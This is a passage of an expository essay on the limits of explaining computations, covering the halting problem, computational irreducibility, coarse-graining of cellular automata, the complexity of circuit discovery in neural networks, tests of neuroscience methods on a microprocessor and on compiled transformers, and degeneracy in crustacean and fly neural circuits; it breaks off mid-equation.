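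The proof assumes that there is a program, the checker, that can always determine whether a given program will stop on a given input, and derives a contradiction. A second program takes the text of any program and uses the checker to determine whether that program would stop if it received its own text as input. If the checker's output is yes, the second program loops forever, and if it is no, the second program stops. When the second program receives its own text, it therefore does the opposite of what the checker predicts, so the checker can't exist.

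Rice's theorem, which Henry Rice published in 1953, extends this result to almost every question about what programs compute. Suppose a detector could determine whether any given program correctly sorts every list. To find out whether a program *P* stops on a particular input, you could write a new program that runs *P* on that input, ignores the result, and then runs bubble sort. The new program sorts lists if *P* stops, and never reaches the sorting step if *P* doesn't. The detector would therefore solve the halting problem, so it can't exist. The same argument works for any property of what a program computes that some programs have and others lack.

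These theorems rule out any single method that works for all programs, but people can still prove that a particular program sorts correctly, as in the proof about bubble sort.

These limits also have little bearing on a single pass through a neural network. A pass goes through a fixed number of layers, so it always finishes, and one can find the result by running it. The input is usually exact, since a text is a list of definite symbols and not a measurement, so the difficulty with the logistic map doesn't arise in that form. One could in principle answer even a question about all possible inputs by trying them all, but there may be far too many. A picture of 28 by 28 pixels, each black or white, has 2^784 possible versions, or about 10^236.

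A language model writes a long text in repeated passes, feeding its output back in each time. Developers normally limit the length of the text, so this process also finishes, even if the model would not have stopped by itself. The remaining question for networks is whether there is a shortcut to the result, or an explanation shorter than the whole calculation.

### Wolfram's argument that there may be no explanation

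The physicist Stephen Wolfram, in *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?* (2024), argues that there is in general no shortcut to predicting a system's state from its rules. His argument rests on *computational irreducibility*, an idea he developed in the 1980s while studying cellular automata. A system is computationally irreducible if finding its state after a million steps can't be done with substantially less work than running all million steps.

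An *elementary cellular automaton* is a row of cells, each black or white. At every step, each cell takes a new colour that depends on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can have eight combinations of colours, and a rule assigns black or white to each, so there are 2^8 = 256 rules. In rule 128, a cell is black only if it and both its neighbours were black. This rule has a shortcut, because a cell is black after 100 steps only if it and the 100 cells on each side were all black at the start. Other rules produce patterns that look random or contain structures that move and collide. Wolfram conjectured from computer experiments that most of these rules are irreducible.

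His 2024 essay applies the idea to training. Wolfram replaced the neural network with a grid of cells in which each position follows either rule 4 or rule 146. The goal was for a pattern that starts from one black cell to survive for exactly 50 steps. He repeatedly switched the rule at one random position and kept the change unless it made the result worse. This procedure reached the goal, but different random changes led to different grids, and most of them worked in ways that looked complicated and had no mechanism he could identify. A person could have reached the goal by putting rule 146 at a single well-chosen position, but the procedure normally did not find that solution. A similar grid learned to compute a simple numerical function after 50,000 changes, again without a visible mechanism.

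Wolfram compares training to making a wall from whatever stones are lying around. He concludes that it finds some complicated process that happens to do the job, rather than building a mechanism. One can trace every step of such a process, but he thinks we can't expect a "global human-level explanation" of it. He also thinks that forcing networks to be understandable would make them much less powerful. But he says every irreducible system contains "pockets of computational reducibility", regularities that people can use to predict some aspects of it. He considers it an open question whether these will be aspects that people care about.

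The experiments show that a trained system can work without the tidy design an engineer would have chosen. They are much weaker evidence of irreducibility, because Wolfram infers it largely from how complicated the grids look and did not prove that any trained network is irreducible. A pass through a network is also short. Irreducibility concerns how the work grows as the number of steps increases without limit, so it has little bearing on a calculation with a hundred layers.

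A system can be irreducible and still have a design-level explanation. Rule 110 is *universal*, meaning that with a suitable starting row it can carry out any computation that a computer can, so no general method can answer every question about its long-run behaviour. People discovered this limit on prediction by understanding how the system is organised. They learned how several types of "particle" move across a regular background and interact, well enough to compute with them.

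### Predicting a coarser description

The physicists Israeli and Goldenfeld had already replied to the broader pessimism about complex systems in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems* (2004). They pointed out that scientists rarely want every detail, and asked whether a *coarse-grained description*, which keeps only a few summary quantities, might be predictable when the full state isn't.

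They divided the row of cells into blocks of *N* and looked for a way of replacing each block with a single symbol, so that the row of symbols follows a rule of its own. The test is that two routes must give the same answer from every starting row:

summary of (the row after *N* steps) = one step of the new rule applied to (the summary of the row)

They managed this for 240 of the 256 elementary rules, including some of every type.

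Rule 146, one of the two in Wolfram's grid, shows how this works. A cell becomes black if it and both its neighbours were black, or if one neighbour was black and the other two cells were white. The resulting patterns look random. But three black cells in a row can only have come from five black cells in a row, those five only from seven, and so on. For three neighbouring cells to be black after 100 steps, they and the 100 cells on each side must all have been black at the start. So if you divide the row into blocks of three and call a block black only when all its cells are black, the blocks follow rule 128, which has a shortcut.

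A system can thus look random and still obey a simple law, so a complicated picture is poor evidence that no such law exists. The argument doesn't show that Wolfram's mixed grids obey one, because it assumes that every cell follows rule 146.

The coarse description loses all detail smaller than a solid block of three cells. In their longer paper, *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, Israeli and Goldenfeld distinguish two kinds of lost detail. Some differences between blocks die out after a few steps, so ignoring them has no long-term effect, but others matter. In rule 146, changing one small white-and-black segment at the start can produce differences that spread without limit, even though the coarse description stays the same. Such a description is correct, but it leaves out details that affect what the system does later.

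A more useful example is rule 184, a simple model of traffic in which a black cell is a car that moves right if the next cell is empty. Israeli and Goldenfeld grouped the cells in pairs and recorded only how many cars each pair held. The result shows where the road is empty, where traffic is flowing and where it is jammed, but not where each car is.

The figure of 240 overstates how much becomes predictable. A description only has to lose some information to count, so the new rule may be as hard to predict as the old one. In rule 110, for instance, the researchers could eliminate 1,131 of the 4,096 possible twelve-cell blocks by merging those whose differences don't last, but the resulting system was no easier to predict in the long run. They did find one predictable description of rule 110, which records only whether a block of five cells is white, black, white, black, white. The rule can't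 produce that sequence, so it never appears after the first step. This is an invariant, but the researchers call it trivial. To their knowledge, rule 110 was also the only elementary rule that anyone had proved irreducible.

The 16 rules they could not coarse-grain are rules 30, 45, 106 and 154, along with the versions obtained by swapping left with right or black with white. They suspected that the obstacle was a lack of computing power. *An Improved Algorithm for Coarse-Graining Cellular Automata* (Song and Grochow, 2020) used a much faster search to check every possible description of one elementary rule by another with blocks of up to seven cells. The same 16 rules remained unsolved, and nobody has a method for proving that a rule has no coarse description at any block size. The search found 56 new coarse-grainings, but 32 of them lead only to rules 0 and 255, so they show only that certain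 blocks never appear.

Israeli and Goldenfeld agree with Wolfram more than they seem to, because their predictable coarse descriptions are what he calls pockets of reducibility. In the cellular automata, such pockets are common and some are informative, but an observer can choose only among the descriptions that are predictable for that system. Someone who wants to predict whether a network will give a dangerous answer gains little from learning that some other summary of its activations is predictable.

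### Why finding a circuit can be harder than running the network

Fully simulating a neural network takes little computation, but finding its design may take an extremely large amount. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) analyses how much by treating the search for circuits as a set of precisely defined computational problems.

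In the basic version, you have a network, an input and a number *u*, and want a circuit of at most *u* neurons that gives the same output as the whole network when you switch off all the others. You can test any proposed circuit by running it once. But a network of 300 neurons has 2^300 possible subsets of neurons, or about 10^90. Adolfi and colleagues proved that this problem is *NP-complete*. Solutions to NP-complete problems are quick to check, but nobody knows a method that finds them quickly in every case, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

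Some of their other results, with "quick" meaning that the time needed grows moderately with the size of the network, are:

| What someone wants to find | For particular known inputs | For every possible input |
|---|---|---|
| A circuit of limited size that gives the network's output by itself | NP-complete | Harder still, unless a standard conjecture is false |
| A small set of neurons whose removal changes the output | NP-complete | At least as hard |
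| A small set of neurons which, if given their activations from another run, make the network produce that run's output | NP-complete | At least as hard |
| A small set of neurons that overlaps every sufficient circuit | At least as hard as NP-complete problems | At least as hard as NP-complete problems |
| A circuit that works, plus one neuron it cannot lose | Quick | Unknown |
| Neurons that respond strongly to one set of inputs and weakly to another | Quick | Unknown |

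The problem in the first row is harder when the circuit must match the network on every possible input, because even checking a proposed circuit means checking it on all of them. A circuit that matches the network on a thousand test sentences may fail on the next one. Adolfi and colleagues think this partly explains why circuits that seem faithful in experiments sometimes fail elsewhere.

The problems remain hard even when the network is shallow or the circuit sought is small. A network of 10,000 neurons has nearly 3 × 10^33 possible sets of ten neurons, and under standard assumptions no method can limit the explosive growth in computing time to circuit size while keeping its growth with network size moderate. For the main versions of the first three problems, the team also ruled out several kinds of guaranteed approximation.

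The problem in the fifth row of the table is easy because the circuit doesn't have to be minimal. You can remove neurons one at a time until the output changes, then put the last one back. The remaining circuit works and depends on that neuron, but it may contain many others that do nothing. Arthur Conmy and colleagues published a widely used automated method in 2023 that also removes components one at a time if doing so has little effect. Adolfi and colleagues argue that this method is well suited to finding these weaker circuits but unlikely to find minimal ones reliably, which would explain why its results vary so much between tasks.

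These proofs concern *multi-layer perceptrons*, simple networks made of successive layers, and treat each neuron as a separate unit. Language models contain such networks, so the results are relevant to neuron-by-neuron searches inside them, but not necessarily to searches that use larger parts or features.

The proofs are about the worst case. They show that no quick method works for every possible network, but trained networks may have a structure that makes them easier. Adolfi and colleagues accept this in principle, though they think the experimental evidence so far suggests otherwise. They also note that researchers can translate the NP-complete versions into a standard logic problem, and that solvers for it often do well in practice despite the same worst-case limit. The results are therefore a good reason to distrust an unproven claim to have found the smallest circuit, or one that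 works on every input, but they don't rule out finding useful circuits in particular networks.

### Which unit does the job is arbitrary

Some details of a network are unpredictable for a simpler reason, which is that its function does not depend on them. Suppose two units in a hidden layer (a layer between the input and the output) have activations 3 and 2, and a unit in the next layer multiplies them by 5 and 1 and adds the results to get 15 + 2 = 17. If you swap the two units along with all their incoming and outgoing weights, the sum becomes 2 + 15, which is still 17. The network gives the same output for every input, but the first unit now has an activation of 2 instead of 3.

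A neural network layer with 512 units has 512! possible orderings, or about 10^1166, and each gives weights that compute the same function. *Git Re-Basin* (Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa, 2022) puts the number for three such layers at 10^3498, compared with an upper estimate of 10^82 atoms in the observable universe. The paper points out that only the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the training examples, determines which of these arrangements a training run reaches.

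Someone might therefore understand the learned algorithm perfectly, and know that exactly one unit in the layer detects an opening bracket, without knowing which one. Since the starting weights usually favour no position, the chance that it is unit 137 is 1 in 512. Understanding the algorithm better can't improve those odds, because the algorithm doesn't specify the unit's position. Like the hash table's starting number, the position has to be read off the particular machine.

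The size of an activation can be arbitrary too. If a unit replaces negative totals with zero, multiplying its incoming weights and constant by ten and dividing its outgoing weights by ten makes its activation ten times larger without changing the network's output. *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) explains that this rescaling fails for units with many other functions, such as the smooth S-shaped ones common in older networks, whereas reordering works with any of them.

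Some parts of a network are not interchangeable, however. The input and output units have fixed meanings, so one can't swap the output for "cat" with the output for "dog". *Interfaces and Modules* (2026) notes that rearranging the numbers inside a convolutional filter, the small grid of weights that an image network slides across a picture, changes the calculation. Some layouts also make hidden units distinguishable. *Beyond Structural Symmetries* (2026) gives the example of sparse networks, in which each unit can have its own pattern of missing connections.

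Researchers can also remove much of the arbitrariness in the order of a network's units by matching them to the units of another network. Ainsworth and colleagues paired each unit in one network with the unit in another that had the most similar activations or weights, and reordered the second network accordingly. For two separately trained ResNet image-recognition networks, they could then blend the weights, which had looked unrelated, in any proportion without increasing the error. Matching worked less well for networks trained on ImageNet, a larger and harder collection of images, so the order of the units did not account for all the differences between those networks.

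Some arbitrary differences between networks remain however their units are reordered. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (Theiss, Saxe and colleagues, 2026) compares networks with one hidden layer by how similar each network's hidden activations are for each pair of inputs. Neuroscientists often use this measure to compare brains with models, partly because the order of the units doesn't affect it. The paper presents networks that compute exactly the same function but have nearly uncorrelated patterns of similarity. One way to construct such networks is to add units whose outgoing weights are all zero or cancel out, which changes the internal state but not the output. The paper also includes networks that have very similar patterns but compute different functions.

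Their examples show what is possible, but not what training usually produces. Theiss and colleagues also proved that, under certain conditions, the version with the smallest overall weights can have only one pattern, in which each component counts in proportion to its contribution to the function. If training favours small weights, real networks may therefore vary less than the constructed ones.

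For these reasons, it is unreasonable to reject an account of how a type of network works because it can't predict the activation of unit 137 in a network of that type that nobody has examined. A fair test would identify the unit by its role, for instance by checking whether some unit becomes active after an opening bracket and inactive after the closing one. Asking for specific predictions is much more reasonable when the account is of one particular trained network. Its weights determine which unit does what, so anyone who claims to have found the bracket detector should be able to identify the unit and predict when it will be active.

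## Tests on machines whose design is already known

Nobody wrote down the algorithm of a trained network, so a researcher who claims to have found its bracket detector has nothing to check the claim against. Researchers can first try a method on a computer chip, whose design engineers have documented, and see whether it recovers that design from recordings of the chip's internal states.

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) ran the best-known test of this kind on the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I, the Commodore 64 and the Atari games console. Another team had already photographed the silicon of several chips and traced the wiring of 3,510 transistors, which are electrical switches. A simulator built from this wiring diagram computes the voltage on every wire and the state of every transistor, producing about 1.5 gigabytes of data per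 second. Jonas and Kording simulated ten seconds each of Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, and treated the three games as if they were behaviours of an animal.

Jonas and Kording could predict every internal state of the chip before they began, and they also knew its design. The chip repeatedly fetches an instruction from memory, and a decoder turns the instruction into signals that switch other parts on or off. The arithmetic unit might then add the contents of two registers, which store one byte each, and the result goes back to a register or to memory. The arithmetic unit contains an adder made of one-bit adders, which are made of logic gates, each built from a few transistors. They wanted to know whether standard methods from neuroscience would lead anyone towards this description.

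### Seven methods from neuroscience

The tests began with the wiring. An algorithm that sorts neurons into types by their connections had already been applied to the part of the chip around three registers. It picked out the transistors that hold a value from one clock tick to the next, those that turn a 1 into a 0 or a 0 into a 1, and those that connect the registers to a shared data line. These groups match real roles in the circuit, but the chip has only one physical type of transistor, and the groups don't show anything about the instruction cycle.

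Next, Jonas and Kording disabled each transistor in turn by forcing it to stay on, and checked whether each of three games still drew its first frame. For 1,565 transistors this made no difference, and for 1,560 it stopped all three games. Another 200 stopped two games, and 186 stopped only one. These 186 transistors belong to adders and other simple parts that any program can use. No part of the chip is specialised for Donkey Kong, although a neuroscientist might be tempted to call some of the 186 "Donkey Kong transistors" because disabling them stopped only that game.

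A *tuning curve* shows how strongly a neuron responds to different values of a stimulus. Jonas and Kording counted each time a transistor switched from off to on as a nerve impulse, and plotted the rate of these impulses against the brightness of the pixel the game had just drawn. A few transistors showed strong tuning, but none of the five they present as examples has a direct role in setting brightness. They suspected that the curves reflected differences between stages of the game.

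They then looked for correlations among 64 transistors. Most pairs were nearly uncorrelated, but the joint patterns of all 64 differed greatly from what independent transistors would produce. Neuroscientists find the same combination in brains and often hope it will reveal how neurons interact, but on the chip it results from very simple interactions.

Averaging activity over patches of the chip, much as electrodes and brain scanners do, produced rhythms that differed between regions and looked rather like brain signals. In the chip, these rhythms are by-products of the computation.

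Jonas and Kording also took the averages from five regions and applied *Granger causality*, which tests whether one signal's past helps to predict another signal. The test correctly indicated that the decoder influences the chip's status bits and that the registers influence the accumulator, the register used for arithmetic. But it missed the accumulator's influence on the other registers in Pitfall, and in Donkey Kong it indicated a link between two parts of the decoder that work independently.

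Finally, they summarised the activity of all 3,510 transistors as a mixture of six underlying signals and compared these with 25 signals whose purpose they knew. Some of the six followed the chip's clock, and one followed the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. This was arguably the best result of the seven, but nobody would have known what the six signals meant without the list of 25.

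Even with complete state data, none of the methods led to the adder or the instruction cycle. The study doesn't show that state data can never yield the design. Jonas and Kording say they could have searched for adders if they had known that a processor has them. *The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) likewise concludes that the study had enough data but lacked a prior theory of which structures do which job, which is a theory problem in Scheall's terms.

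The verdict also rests on the judgement of two people who already knew how the chip worked. They did not ask outsiders to work out its organisation from the results. Scientists normally use early findings to plan better experiments, and a team that had noticed the clock and the read-write signal might have done the same. It is hard to say how much of the chip they would have worked out.

### Is the chip a fair test?

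Critics can object that a chip is very unlike a brain. Jonas and Kording list many of the differences: neurons are noisy, have far more inputs than transistors and work in parallel on a much larger scale, and evolution does not design things as engineers do. They reply that most of these differences should make the chip easier to understand. This is a good reply to objections about noise and size, but it is weaker when a method relies on a property of brains that chips lack. They concede, for instance, that tuning curves may be more justified in brains, whose areas are more strongly modular, though they suspect that this modularity is partly an illusion.

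The choice of behaviours is a more serious weakness. Starting up a video game uses many parts of the chip at once, and nobody was playing, so the experiment covered only a narrow range of states. Jonas and Kording agree that they would have learned more from removing transistors if the chip had been repeating a single arithmetic operation. They chose games because neuroscientists can't make an animal use only one part of its brain. This makes the comparison with neuroscience fairer, but the results are weaker evidence of what the methods could achieve in a well-controlled experiment. The experiment also measured damage crudely, by whether a game drew its first frame, whereas brain damage often changes behaviour in subtle ways.

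The study also left out some methods. In *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?*, Benster points to experiments that stimulate small groups of neurons and record what happens elsewhere. On a chip, one could vary the voltages at a single transistor until its behaviour was clear, then do the same with a handful to discover the logic gates, and then with an adder. This would probably work, although it helps to know where an adder begins and ends. Benster admits that nobody knows what the brain's corresponding modules are, or whether it has any.

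*Reverse Engineering and Robotics as Tools for Analyzing Neural Circuits* examines a fly circuit of fewer than a hundred neurons that tracks which way the head is pointing. The paper works out the circuit's effective layout, then searches for connection strengths that would make it behave as a "ring attractor", a ring of neurons whose peak of activity moves round as the fly turns. The analysis succeeded, but it started with a theory of what the circuit does.

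### A second attempt on the same chip

Kording returned to the chip with the narrower question of whether an algorithm could learn to recognise, from voltages alone, which transistors influence which. In *Learning domain-specific causal discovery from time series*, Wang and Kording (2022) first established the right answers by disturbing transistors one at a time and recording which others changed within half a clock cycle. In one stretch of Donkey Kong, only about 300 of 36,000 transistor pairs showed an influence.

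A neural network was trained on undisturbed recordings of pairs from one half of the chip, with the right answers supplied, and tested on pairs from the other half. On the measure used, a perfect ranking scores 1 and guessing scores close to zero when true influences are this rare. The network averaged 0.48 on Donkey Kong, while correlation and Granger causality both averaged 0.13. It did about as well on Pitfall and Space Invaders, which were not in its training data.

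So the voltages contained much more information about causes than the standard methods had extracted. However, the network needed thousands of correct answers from the same chip, which neuroscientists don't have for a brain. Even a complete list of influences would fall far short of a description of registers and adders. The experiment also showed that such a list is only valid for a particular moment. Disturbing transistor 452 changed many others at one point in the game and very few at two earlier points, though the wiring stayed the same. Other researchers have since adopted the chip as a test case, and *The Landscape of Causal Discovery Data* (2024) includes it among the datasets for methods that infer causes.

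### Turning a program into weights

In *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, Lindsay (2022) agrees that neuroscientists should test their tools but prefers neural networks to chips as the test system. Networks share some basic properties with brains, such as units that add up weighted inputs, and experimenters can record and alter everything in them. Researchers can also build a network from a program, so that they have a known algorithm to check against.

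*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) describes a compiler that turns human-written programs into transformers, so the design of each transformer is known in advance. A transformer keeps a list of numbers for each position in a text, and its layers add to these lists in turn. *Attention heads* copy information from one position to another, while small multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs) work on each position separately. The programs are written in RASP, a language whose operations correspond to these two kinds of component. *Thinking Like Transformers* (Gail Weiss and colleagues, 2021) introduced RASP.

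One of Lindner and colleagues' programs computes, at every position, what fraction of the letters so far are "x". For the text "xacx" it first marks each x, which gives 1, 0, 0, 1, and then averages the marks up to each position, which gives 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2. Tracr turns the program into weights in six steps:

1. It draws the program as a graph, in which the letters lead to the marks and the marks lead to the fractions.
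2. It works out which values each variable can take. A mark is 0 or 1, and in texts of up to three letters a fraction is 0, 1/3, 1/2, 2/3 or 1.
3. It replaces each operation with a ready-made component. Marking an x concerns one position at a time, so it becomes an MLP. Averaging combines several positions, so it becomes an attention head.
4. It assigns the components to layers, so that each comes after those it depends on.
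5. It reserves separate places in the list of numbers for each variable.
6. It writes out the weights.

The resulting network has 14 numbers per position. Twelve represent the input, one holds the mark and one holds the fraction. Anyone who knows the program and where each variable is stored can predict, without running the network, that the mark at the fourth position of "xacx" will be 1. Knowing the design of a compiled network therefore lets a person predict particular activations, because the compiler assigned each variable its place.

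Tracr can also compile a sorting program. For each number in the list, the network counts how many others are smaller, and a later attention head moves the number to the position given by that count. For 4, 1, 5, 2, 3 the counts are 3, 0, 4, 1, 2, so the 4 moves to fourth place.

### Planting a circuit by training

Compiled networks are unusual in that most of their weights and activations are zero and no two features share a dimension, whereas features in trained networks often seem to. According to *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026), they also often have more layers than they need. A search method could do well on compiled networks just because their unused parts are easy to recognise.

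In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) therefore trained new networks to copy the compiled ones. Suppose the program for counting x's is processing "xacx", and a researcher replaces its marks with those from "aaaa". The program will now give zero at every position. Training rewards the new network for also giving zeros when the activations of the corresponding component are replaced with those from "aaaa". It also penalises the network if replacing the activations of any component outside the planned circuit changes the output. Without that penalty, components outside the circuit also affected the output. InterpBench contains 86 networks made in this way, 85 of them from compiled programs.

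To score a search method, researchers use it to rank all the connections in a network by how likely they are to belong to the circuit. The usual score is the chance that a randomly chosen connection from the true circuit ranks above a randomly chosen one from outside it. If the method rates two connections in the circuit at 0.9 and 0.4, and three outside it at 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1, the connection in the circuit ranks higher in five of the six pairs, so the method scores 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

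Gupta and colleagues tested five methods on 16 of the networks. The method of Arthur Conmy and colleagues, which removes components one at a time, clearly outperformed one that learns which components to keep. An earlier comparison on circuits found by hand had not shown which of the two was better. The results of Conmy's method were statistically indistinguishable from those of a refined version of *attribution patching*, which estimates the effect of each removal from gradients (how sensitive the output is to small changes). The unrefined version of attribution patching did badly.

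In *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network to recognise circuits in other networks. They added eight networks to the benchmark, used 25 cases for training and selection, and tested the trained network on 16 others. Its median score was 0.946, and it scored below about 0.84 on a quarter of the test cases. A second method, fitted separately to each case, reached a median of 0.950.

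These scores make the methods look more accurate than they are. If a circuit contains 10 of a network's 1,000 connections, a method that scores 0.95 still ranks an average of about 50 false connections above each true one. Wang and Kording had noticed the same problem on the chip, where plain correlation scored 0.87 on this measure but 0.13 on the stricter one.

### Do the scores carry over to ordinary networks?

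Gupta and colleagues compared their InterpBench networks with ones that had learned the same tasks by ordinary training. They removed the components that Conmy's method rejected, at various levels of strictness, and recorded how accuracy changed. The results for InterpBench networks correlated at 0.80 with those for ordinary networks, against 0.57 for compiled networks. The InterpBench networks' weights were also distributed much more like ordinary weights than the compiled networks' were. But networks trained without the penalty, whose circuits are partly wrong, did slightly better on both comparisons. A network can evidently pass these tests without being organised in any particular way, so they are weak evidence that ordinary networks are organised like the planted ones.

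One InterpBench task allows a more direct comparison between a planted circuit and a real one. The task is to complete sentences such as "Mary and John went out, and John gave a drink to" with the right name, and the planted circuit is modelled on one that researchers had found by hand in GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. In the planted version, replacing the activations of a typical component in the circuit changed 99 percent of the answers, and replacing those of a component outside it changed almost none. In GPT-2, the averages were about 3 percent inside the circuit and 1 percent outside, excluding one early component whose status is unclear, and some components outside the circuit had more effect than some inside it. The circuit found in GPT-2 may be incomplete, but the real network seems to spread the computation across far more components, which would make its circuits harder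 to find.

The planted circuits are not perfectly known either, so the "right answer" in such a benchmark is an approximation. Gupta and colleagues took the network that computes the fraction of x's and replaced everything outside the circuit with average activations. None of the network's answers stayed within 0.05 of the correct one. However, replacing so many activations at once can disrupt any network, and several others performed well.

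Gupta and colleagues argue that their benchmark is still useful as a minimum requirement, because a method that fails on such small, simple networks will not give faithful results on large ones. Jonas and Kording make the same argument about chips and brains. The argument is reasonable in general, but it depends on the simpler system being easier to analyse in every respect. The InterpBench networks have unusually small gradients, possibly because of how they were trained, and Gupta and colleagues suspect that this is why some gradient-based methods did badly. These methods might do better on an ordinary network.

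There is some evidence that small trained networks resemble compiled ones. In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) reversed the compilation process by rewriting small trained transformers as RASP programs. They then searched for a small part of each program that was enough to do the task. For networks that also worked on longer inputs than those in training, they often found a simple, readable program. However, they tested only algorithmic tasks for which a short program was known to be possible, and much of what a language model does may have no such program.

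To make the test more realistic, *Tracr-Injection* (2025) trains a compiled algorithm into an existing language model, so that a known procedure sits among everything else the model has learned. This deals with the objection that each InterpBench network performs only one task, but a person still wrote the planted algorithm.

Lindsay thinks it is risky to rely on known answers at all. Researchers who know what they are looking for may credit a method with a discovery that they partly supplied, and test cases with tidy designs favour methods that find tidy designs. She would rather apply a method to a trained network that nobody understands, use the result to predict what a new intervention will do, and then carry out the intervention. This test doesn't need a known answer, but a wrong account can sometimes pass it, as with the two sorting programs that both put the largest number last. The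 two kinds of test seem to work best together, because a planted circuit can reveal that a method finds things that aren't there, and new interventions can check the method's findings in networks where nobody planted anything.

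## Experiments on nervous systems with known wiring

The wiring diagram of the 6502 was enough to simulate every voltage on the chip, because its transistors are all of one kind. Neurons vary much more. A *connectome*, a map of the connections between neurons in a nervous system, usually shows how many synapses (points of contact) join each pair of neurons, but it doesn't show how strong a single synapse is, how easily a neuron fires or how fast it responds. A connectome therefore gives part of the form of *F* in the state equation but leaves many parameters unknown.

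### One rhythm from many circuits

In a small circuit in crabs and lobsters, much else can vary while the wiring stays the same. The circuit produces the *pyloric rhythm*, a repeating three-part pattern that drives part of the stomach (Byrnes's example of a puzzling circuit with a simple output). A pacemaker group of three neurons fires a burst, followed by a neuron called LP and then by five to eight neurons called PY. The chemical synapses between these neurons are all inhibitory, so the pacemaker silences the others while it fires. When the inhibition wears off, they rebound and fire bursts.

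Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004), in *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters*, simulated 20,250,000 versions of this circuit to find out how precisely an animal has to tune it. They simplified the circuit to three cells, one for each group, with seven synapses between them. They used five versions of the pacemaker, five of LP and six of PY, giving 150 combinations of neurons. Each synapse had five or six possible strengths, from zero to strong enough to hold the receiving cell's voltage almost fixed, giving 135,000 combinations of synaptic strengths.

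About 4 million of these circuits (20 percent) fired in the right order. The team then compared them with recordings from 99 lobsters on 15 measures, such as the length of a cycle and the gaps between bursts. 452,516 circuits (2.2 percent of the total) fell within the lobsters' normal range on all 15 measures. These circuits included all 150 combinations of neurons, and six of the seven synapses covered the whole range of strengths, including zero.

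Biologists call this *degeneracy*, meaning that differently built or tuned systems produce the same behaviour. The simulations also showed the reverse, that circuits with the same synaptic strengths can behave differently if their neurons differ. With one fixed set of strengths, some combinations of neurons produced a normal-looking rhythm, but in another combination LP fired continuously and the other cells stayed silent. So someone who knows the wiring and has watched the rhythm can explain how the circuit works, but can't say how strong most of its synapses are. Nor can anyone tell from the synaptic strengths whether there will be a rhythm at all without also knowing the properties of the neurons.

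Almost 98 percent of the circuits failed the stricter test, so not just any settings will do. The seventh synapse, from LP to PY, was also nearly always weak in the successful circuits. On a scale that went up to 100 nanosiemens, it exceeded 3 in only 0.1 percent of them. The same synapse is weak in real animals.

How much degeneracy researchers find depends partly on how closely they require the outputs to agree. Prinz and colleagues still found a lot under a very strict requirement. They picked a circuit with a medium-length cycle and found 633 others that differed from it by less than 10 percent on all 15 measures, yet most of the synapses in this group varied over the full range. The standard mattered more in *ApproxBrain* (2026), which describes a search for the smallest set of neurons that could do a task in a wiring-based model. Only one set passed at an error tolerance of 0.05, but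 at least three passed at 0.10.

A simulation can show that many settings would work, but not that living animals use them. *Models wagging the dog* (Nowotny, Szucs and colleagues) challenged the conclusion that real circuits have such different parameters. Prinz and colleagues themselves note that a real circuit also has to work when various chemicals alter its neurons, which could rule out many of the settings that worked in simulation. However, earlier measurements had found that the membrane currents of the same identifiable neuron differed severalfold between animals. Real animals therefore vary considerably, though perhaps not over the full range in the simulations.

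The result doesn't seem to depend on the particular neuron models either. *When can neuronal activity-dependent homeostatic plasticity maintain circuit-level properties?* describes a set of much simpler model circuits that all fired in the same order with similar timing, even though seven of their 15 parameters spanned more than 94 percent of the allowed range.

### What heat reveals

Two circuits that behave alike under normal conditions may behave differently when conditions change. Moderate warming mostly speeds up the crab's rhythm. According to *Temperature compensation in a small rhythmic circuit*, the frequency doubles or triples over a 15°C range, while the neurons keep firing in the same order and at the same points in the cycle. But at extreme temperatures the circuits "crash", and Onasch and Gjorgjieva (2020) point out in *Circuit Stability to Perturbations Reveals Hidden Variability*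 that they crash differently in different animals. How a circuit fails depends on settings that made no difference to its normal rhythm.

Onasch and Gjorgjieva looked for hidden differences among 7,690 model circuits, each made of two neurons that inhibit each other and fire in turn. All of the circuits alternated in nearly the same way, but when the researchers strengthened or weakened one of a neuron's membrane currents, some kept their rhythm and others lost it. Knowing the strengths of a few currents was often enough to predict how a circuit would respond to a particular change. A person may therefore be able to predict a breakdown without knowing every parameter, but has to know which ones matter for that kind of breakdown.

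A connectome may leave out the parameters that matter most. In *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances*, Fournier, Alonso and Marder (2025) built 100 models of the pyloric circuit with similar rhythms but very different settings. Each model had 27 neuronal conductances and seven synaptic ones. The team changed one set or the other by random amounts, 1,000 times for each size of change, and counted how often the rhythm survived. In all 100 models, it survived changes to the synapses better than changes of the same percentage to the neurons. Part of the gap may come from changing 27 quantities at once instead of seven. Still, an observer with a perfect record of every synapse would know little about how close such a circuit was to failing.

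Degeneracy also makes averages risky, because a neuroscientist who averages the settings of many healthy circuits may get a combination that no healthy animal has. Bernard (2023), in *Brain's Best Kept Secret*, compares the problem to an unreliable machine for finding the square root of 4. If half its answers are near 2 and half near −2, their average is near 0, which is not a square root of 4.

### Predicting a fly's neurons from their wiring

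The pyloric studies show that wiring alone leaves much about a circuit undetermined. But researchers usually also know what a circuit is for. In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024) tested whether the wiring and the task together are enough to predict what individual neurons do.

They modelled the part of the fruit fly's brain that detects motion, with 45,669 neurons of 64 types. The voltage *V* of each neuron follows an equation of this form:

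*τ* d*V*/d*t* = *V*₀ − *V* + *e* + Σ *s* *n* *a* max(0, *V*ⱼ)

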